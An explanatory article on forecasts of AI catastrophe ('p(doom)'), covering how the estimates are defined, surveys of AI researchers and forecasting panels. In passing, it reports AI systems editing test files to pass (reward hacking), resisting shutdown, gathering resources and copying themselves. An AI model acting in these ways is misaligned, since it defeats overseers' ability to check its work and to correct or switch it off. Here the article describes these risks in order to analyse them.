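# Forecasts of AI catastrophe: why they are contested, and what overconfident ones do to public debate

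## What a forecast of AI catastrophe says

A forecast of AI catastrophe, or doom forecast, is a prediction that advanced artificial intelligence will, or may well, kill all humans or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Many forecasters give no probability, and the probabilities that others give vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios article, reported that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, put the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, considered catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, had said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

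The worry centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One reason for the worry is misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding results that look good, and some of those results may not be good. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023), saying that a system rewarded for writing programs that pass tests might learn to edit the file that contains the tests. This fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that plans better than its overseers could do far more damage with it, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. In the same report, Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, rejected this picture, arguing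 that machines lack the wants that evolution gave humans.

People can misuse an AI system even when it works as intended. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how AI could let one motivated person do work that once took a team of experts, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. They say that races between developers make every other danger worse, because a company or country that fears falling behind has reason to release a system before testing it properly. They also describe slower routes to catastrophe, in which people hand over so much work and judgement to AI that they lose power without any single system misbehaving.

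### The term p(doom)

The usual shorthand for these estimates is p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The expression probably dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum of the online "rationalist" community, whose members often put probabilities on their beliefs. Some readers later credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, who firmly believes that superintelligence would kill everyone but dislikes the expression. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, reprints his complaint that people trade the number at parties like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

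The subject reached the wider public in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its release. They included the heads of three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei), as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

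The sentence contains no probability or date. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%, so the list of names is evidence that prominent people take the risk seriously, but not of how large they think it is. The organisers wanted to make the concern easier to voice, and including a number would have made that harder.

People began giving numbers anyway. In July ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, described "What's your p(doom)?" as a "dark in-joke" among AI experts. By December Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term to general readers as slang and calling people with high estimates "doomers". ABC News had found critics using that label more broadly, to dismiss anyone who theorised about such futures. The broader use covers both people who think extinction is likely and people who think a 2% chance of it justifies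 some expense, so the word appears below only in quotation.

### Four parts of a usable estimate

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people concerned about AI should stop using the term "p(doom)" because it can stand for more than a dozen different quantities. A less drastic remedy is to state the outcome, the deadline, the conditions assumed, and whose judgement it is, since an estimate needs all four to be usable.

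The easiest thing to misunderstand about a forecast is which outcome it covers. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom"; others include the collapse of civilisation, or a world in which people survive but no longer run their affairs. A commenter on King's post imagined two people who both think disempowerment is very likely and are not very worried about extinction. One gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, while the other says 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that AI is worth the risk. The first then wrongly concludes that the second expects humanity to stay in charge. Forecasting panels often ask about a still milder outcome, a global catastrophe, in which at least about 10% of the people alive die. Humanity could recover from that, and Grey and Segerie use the possibility of recovery to distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones.

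The deadline matters because risk accumulates. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year would come to about 10% over ten years and about 63% over a century. King found some people using p(doom) for the next five to ten years, others for the next 80 to 200, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently using it for all of the future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, did give a deadline in the post that set off a public dispute in September 2026. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

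Conditions are harder to spot, since they are often stated only in an "if" clause. Axios also quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if developers build it "without more robust alignment". This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming another is true. To get an overall p(doom) from it, somebody would also have to estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligence that way. An unconditional or "all-things-considered" figure has to allow for everything that governments and companies may yet do to prevent the catastrophe.

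People disagree about which version to ask for. Yudkowsky wants estimates tied to a course of action, and the post that reprints his complaint recommends at least separating the overall risk from the risk "if we build superintelligence soon" with present techniques. A commenter objected that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that listeners would take it for a prediction of what will happen. The conditional figure seems more useful for choosing a policy but easier to misquote.

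A forecast depends on whose judgement it reports, and even one person may have two answers. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions. A group's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median (the middle answer) is 1% and the mean is 9.9%, and either could be published as what "experts" think.

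### One belief, four figures

An example shows how much these choices can change a forecast. Suppose a person believes there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050. If that happens, she thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses power over its future and a 5% chance that it goes extinct. The 20% includes the 5%, because she counts extinction as a form of losing power. For simplicity, suppose also that any catastrophe would soon follow the arrival of superintelligence, and that there would be none without it.

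The overall probability by 2050 is then 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% for disempowerment and 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% for extinction. She can truthfully report 20%, 12%, 5% or 3%, depending on which outcome she means and whether she multiplies by the 0.60.

| Reported p(doom) | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Permanent disempowerment, including extinction | If superintelligence arrives by 2050 |
| 12% | Permanent disempowerment, including extinction | None |
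| 5% | Extinction | If superintelligence arrives by 2050 |
| 3% | Extinction | None |

The largest figure is nearly seven times the smallest, and she has not changed her mind about anything. Dropping the simplifying assumption adds one more term. In full, the probability of disempowerment is

P(D) = P(S) × P(D if S) + P(not S) × P(D if not S),

where D is disempowerment and S is the arrival of superintelligence. If she also gave weaker AI a 1% chance of bringing about the same result, the total would rise by 0.40 × 0.01, to 12.4%.

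It is just as common for people to give the same figure while holding different views. A second person might think superintelligence has only a 15% chance of arriving by 2050 but an 80% chance of disempowering humanity if it does, which also gives an overall figure of 12%. Their priorities would differ. She would want to know how to make superintelligence safe, while he might see little urgency now but want a ban if the technology came near. Yudkowsky made this objection when he wrote that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models" of how events will go.

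Real estimates have the same structure. Bengio told ABC News in 2023 that he put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%. That estimate relied partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. If he thought catastrophe could happen only if AI reached that level within the decade, his 20% overall estimate was equivalent to a 40% chance of catastrophe if it did. A reader who saw the two figures in different newspapers would think that he had changed his mind or that one of the papers had got it wrong.

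### What the percentage means

A p(doom) of 20% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, given what they know. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, makes clear that there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The word "doom" does not imply that the outcome is inevitable. Engineers can base a failure rate for an aircraft part on tests and past failures, whereas a 10% from an AI researcher may, as Axios put it, be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

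Subjective probabilities need not be arbitrary, because other people can check them against events. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, so a single wet day after a 10% forecast is little evidence against the forecaster. To grade individual forecasts, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the day stays dry and 0.81 if it rains, and a lower average score is better.

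Overconfidence means stating a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence supports. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% is claiming that only about one in ten thousand judgements made with equal confidence would be wrong, and someone who puts it at 0.01% is claiming the same reliability for the opposite conclusion. If they started at even odds, either would need evidence favouring their conclusion by about ten thousand to one. Such evidence exists for many predictions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. People who confidently predict catastrophe and people who confidently dismiss it bear an equal burden of showing that it exists for the behaviour of a technology nobody has yet built.

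A precise-looking figure can hide vagueness, which is a different fault from overconfidence. One reader of King's post calculated that if a forecaster's 10% could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, it commits them to little more than a range from about 1% to about 50%. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* includes the advice that most people should give a range for this reason. It also argues for ranges over words such as "unlikely", which listeners interpret differently.

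The usual way of checking forecasts fails for human extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. People can only ever observe survival, which carries little information for most forecasts. Suppose one person gave a 20% probability of extinction by some date and another gave 1%. Survival past that date had a probability of 80% on the first view and 99% on the second, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.24. Survival would count heavily against someone who had said 99.99% with the same deadline. Someone who had said 0.01% could never be shown to be badly wrong, because extinction would leave no one to notice.

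Tetlock's research also produced the idea of the superforecaster, a person selected for an excellent record on short-range, checkable questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. Such a record is evidence of good judgement in general, but weaker evidence of skill on a question with no precedent and a deadline decades away, where the forecaster has had no feedback to learn from. Forecasting smaller disasters as well partly addresses this problem. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock to estimate how likely AI is to cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger risks. How much we can learn depends on whether small disasters and an existential one would have the same causes, and a good record of forecasting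 the small ones cannot show this.

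## What AI researchers say when asked

Because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, several research groups have surveyed people who build or study AI. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the questions and respondents differed. The typical respondent to the best-known survey gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. In a later, larger survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. A group of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25%.

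Some survey questions don't call for a probability. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reported that 36% of the language-technology researchers who responded agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. People with low or high estimates of the risk could agree with that wording, as they could with the one-sentence statement of 2023, so the 36% is little evidence of anyone's p(doom).

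### Asking for a probability

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for a completed survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses.

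Respondents who reached the extinction question saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the third narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
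|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means of 16.2% and 14.4% come from different questions, the first without a deadline and the second with one. The gap of 1.8 percentage points may be due to chance in which respondents saw which version. It is about 1.7 times its standard error (a measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance), which is weak evidence of a real difference.

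All three means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave high answers. The middle half of answers to the basic version spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range was between 0% and the median of 5%, so the top was between 19% and 24%. A quarter of respondents gave at least 19% and half gave 5% or less, so neither "5%" nor "16%" describes a view that most AI researchers share.

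Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet respondents gave it the highest mean and median, and its median was twice that for AI in general. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the 2022 edition of the survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI.

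Respondents also answered a broader question about the long run. Assuming that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, they divided 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

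AI Impacts collected these answers three years ago, when opinion about the pace of AI was already changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median probabilities of extinction stayed the same.

### Probability and worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run in June and July 2024 by a team at University College London. The team thought that asking for probabilities was a mistake, because it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI-related papers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. More common answers were malicious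 use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In a separate question, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

Karanam answered the question in the title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She had sorted most of the replies into categories herself. But the 3% cannot settle whether researchers are concerned, because naming a top worry, unlike estimating the probability of one outcome, requires a person to rank every outcome against the others. That ranking depends on how near and familiar each outcome is, as well as how likely it is.

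A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes extinction and a 90% chance that fake videos distort the next election might well answer "misinformation" in the London team's survey. If every AI researcher held these views and answered the same way, the London team would correctly report that nobody named existential risk, and AI Impacts would correctly report a median estimate of 5%.

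AI Impacts' own respondents gave similar answers when Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%).

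The 3.4% also includes only answers coded as existential risk. Another 4.0% of the London answers were coded as "alignment and control", 2.0% as advanced AI, 1.6% as unspecified safety fears and 1.0% as disempowerment. Coders could put an answer into as many as three categories, so these percentages may overlap, but together the five categories cover at most 12% of answers. Karanam conceded that, because of these other categories, the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She also found that few of the people who worried about misuse described what they had in mind, which could have ranged from spam to a man-made plague.

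Even so, the two surveys are hard to reconcile. Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Someone who firmly believed that would have good reason to rank this risk above deepfakes. The different samples may explain part of the gap, but it also seems likely that many respondents made up a probability on the spot and do not otherwise think about it or act on it.

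### Asking specialists in risk

People who work on the dangers of AI give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

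The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and anything else that might end human control of the future. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

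This group's high median is unsurprising, since people who consider the risk negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. The specialists may still be right, because they have also spent the most time on the subject, and a survey cannot separate the effect of study from the effect of selection. Selection alone can produce a high median. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event had a median of about 50% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

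A larger study of specialists set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in AI risk, run by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered.

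On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They gave misalignment about a 17% chance, falling to 9% if governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Even with such measures, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

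"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a financial loss could qualify even if nobody died. These probabilities therefore can't be compared with the 5% or the 25% for extinction and disempowerment, even though they are similar in size.

These estimates also don't add up to an overall probability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. The overall probability depends heavily on that correlation. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If all the risks tended to occur together, the overall figure could be as low as that of the largest one, 21.5%. The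 University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gave the result as "at least a 10 per cent probability" of catastrophic outcomes from AI, which is true on the experts' numbers but understates them.

### Six prominent estimates

News reports often quote individuals instead of surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts a 2024 social media post in which Yampolskiy gave his p(doom) as 99% with a 2023 post in which LeCun gave his as below 1%. The table lists both alongside statements by four other people who have shaped the debate.

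| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99%; later 99.99% | 2024; reported September 2026 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No figure, but close to certain | Book published in 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Above 50% on his own impression; 10% to 20% after allowing for others' views | June 2024 | Existential risk from AI |
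| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | Catastrophe; rests partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Reported September 2026, from earlier remarks | Catastrophe caused by AI |
| Yann LeCun | Below 1% | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

Small differences in a percentage matter a lot near 0% or 100%. Humanity's chance of escaping catastrophe is a hundred times lower under one of Yampolskiy's two figures than under the other. Field describes LeCun's position as "effectively zero", but "below 1%" would also cover 0.9%, and few people would board a plane with a 0.9% chance of crashing. Yudkowsky's view is conditional, so it cannot go on the same scale as the others.

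Reporters seek out these six because they are famous, because their views are striking, or both, so they are not a representative sample. When AI Impacts asked about the long run, only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a 25% or greater chance. Hinton's own impression would put him in that top tenth, along with Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky.

### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. He is right that the long-run question includes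 it, so that question's 5% median is a conditional probability and should not be reported as an overall one. The three questions about extinction do not include the assumption.

AI Impacts' own data give some support to his broader complaint that the framing pushes answers upwards. The long-run question covered "extremely bad" outcomes, which ought to include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and it assumed that very powerful AI exists, which ought to make those outcomes more likely. It should therefore have produced the highest mean, but its mean of 9% was the lowest. Respondents had to weigh good outcomes against bad ones on that question, whereas on the extinction questions they gave a probability for a single disaster. The median hardly changed, so the framing seems to have mattered most to people who gave high answers.

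Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, replied that the world should have at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, she argued that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. She added that governments deciding whether to regulate a technology are relying on somebody's guess in any case.

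**Self-selection.** 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace answered that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since interest in the subject is very unlikely to have drawn them in.

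This makes a large bias unlikely, but a modest one would lower the median. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If researchers who hold that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, they would be a minority of the field, and the true median would be below 5%. Response bias has less effect on the finding that many researchers see a substantial risk. Even if those who gave 10% or more were three times as likely to respond, they would make up about 17% of the field, compared with 38% of respondents.

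This objection applies more strongly to the London survey. Grace criticised its lower response rate and the apparent lack of any reported effort to measure or reduce the bias from people who did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

Different groups of respondents to AI Impacts' survey contradicted one another on questions much simpler than extinction. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, while another gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. The form of the question also affected the answers. The 50% point for tasks was 17 years away when AI Impacts supplied the probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when it supplied the year and asked for a probability.

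Answers about very small risks may be even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a millionfold after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. This suggests that AI researchers might type "5%" when they mean something tiny, but Grace doubts it, because a person with one in a million in mind would more naturally type 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's, whereas lower figures would be expected if reflection reduced people's estimates. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment.

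A different objection is that AI researchers underestimate the danger because they have never studied it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference. He asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain power and stay switched on. He found that 21% knew it well or fairly well, though his abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had "heard of" it. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

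The experts who knew the idea were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, are both well read and worried, and may have produced much of the correlation by themselves.

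Other results in the same survey suggest that ignorance is not the main explanation. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea that most of them could not identify by name. Field also had each participant read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that the warnings had more effect than an ordinary news article. The experts most concerned about AI knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning.

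Even knowing the arguments would not make someone a good forecaster. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and Saeri and colleagues say the same of their risk specialists. Both teams chose people for their knowledge of AI. On panels that include people chosen for their forecasting record, the superforecasters often give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes from AI than the subject experts do.

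## What forecasting panels find, and how good their record is

Members of a forecasting panel may spend weeks on the kind of question about human extinction that a survey respondent may answer in a minute. They may write down their reasons, read other people's, and revise their answers. Organisers usually recruit some members for their knowledge of the subject and others for their record as superforecasters. The organisers report the median answer, which tends to be more accurate than most individual answers because people's errors partly cancel out.

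A panel's questions must be precise enough for other people to settle later, but a precise question can exclude closely related events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

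The institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran all the human panels discussed below. It cannot wait for distant outcomes before rewarding accuracy, so its 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer their predictions were to the others' answers, the higher they scored. This rewards skill at predicting other forecasters' answers, which may not be the same as skill at predicting events.

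### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants worked through four stages, alone and in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The AI-only figures, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute, are lower.

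| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A global catastrophe here meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and "extinction" included a fall in population to below 5,000. The expert figures for AI came from only about 30 AI specialists, so dividing their 3% by the 6% for extinction from any cause would not show what share of extinction risk the experts as a whole attributed to AI.

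Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from a nuclear catastrophe. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share despite their low figures for it, and so did the other group.

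Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive did not explain most of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour completely. Superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Participants who gave low figures argued that AI would have difficulty reaching millions of people in remote places and that humans would probably fight back. Others replied that AI might improve itself until it could overcome these obstacles, and that it would need to succeed only once.

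Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had argued in written threads, in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

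The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general.

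People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

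### Looking for the crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

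The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by a fifth, and many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring two disagreeing people closer together. They wanted questions that would mostly be answered by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was after learning it. One of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by 1.2 points, or about 5%. None of the near-term questions they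 examined explained most of the disagreement.

Finding a much better question would have been surprising. A consistent forecaster's current probability is already the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If a sceptic expects new evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress produced no such abilities. Otherwise, the two groups cared about different evidence. The concerned participants ranked questions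 about alignment research highly, whereas the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from near-term economic effects or from progress in most AI abilities.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work, counting only mental ability. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being. Many sceptics therefore saw serious harm as a real possibility, but these outcomes are much broader than extinction, so the groups may not have agreed about extinction itself. They disagreed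 widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

Those dates reflected different ideas about what normally happens. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Two months of discussion did not change those starting points. A forecaster's choice of reference class (the past cases used to set a starting probability) can therefore account for much of the gap before anyone discusses how AI works.

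### The expert panel of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's current project, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined much as in the 2022 tournament. The experts answered three times, once with no assumption about AI progress and once for each of two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

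| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

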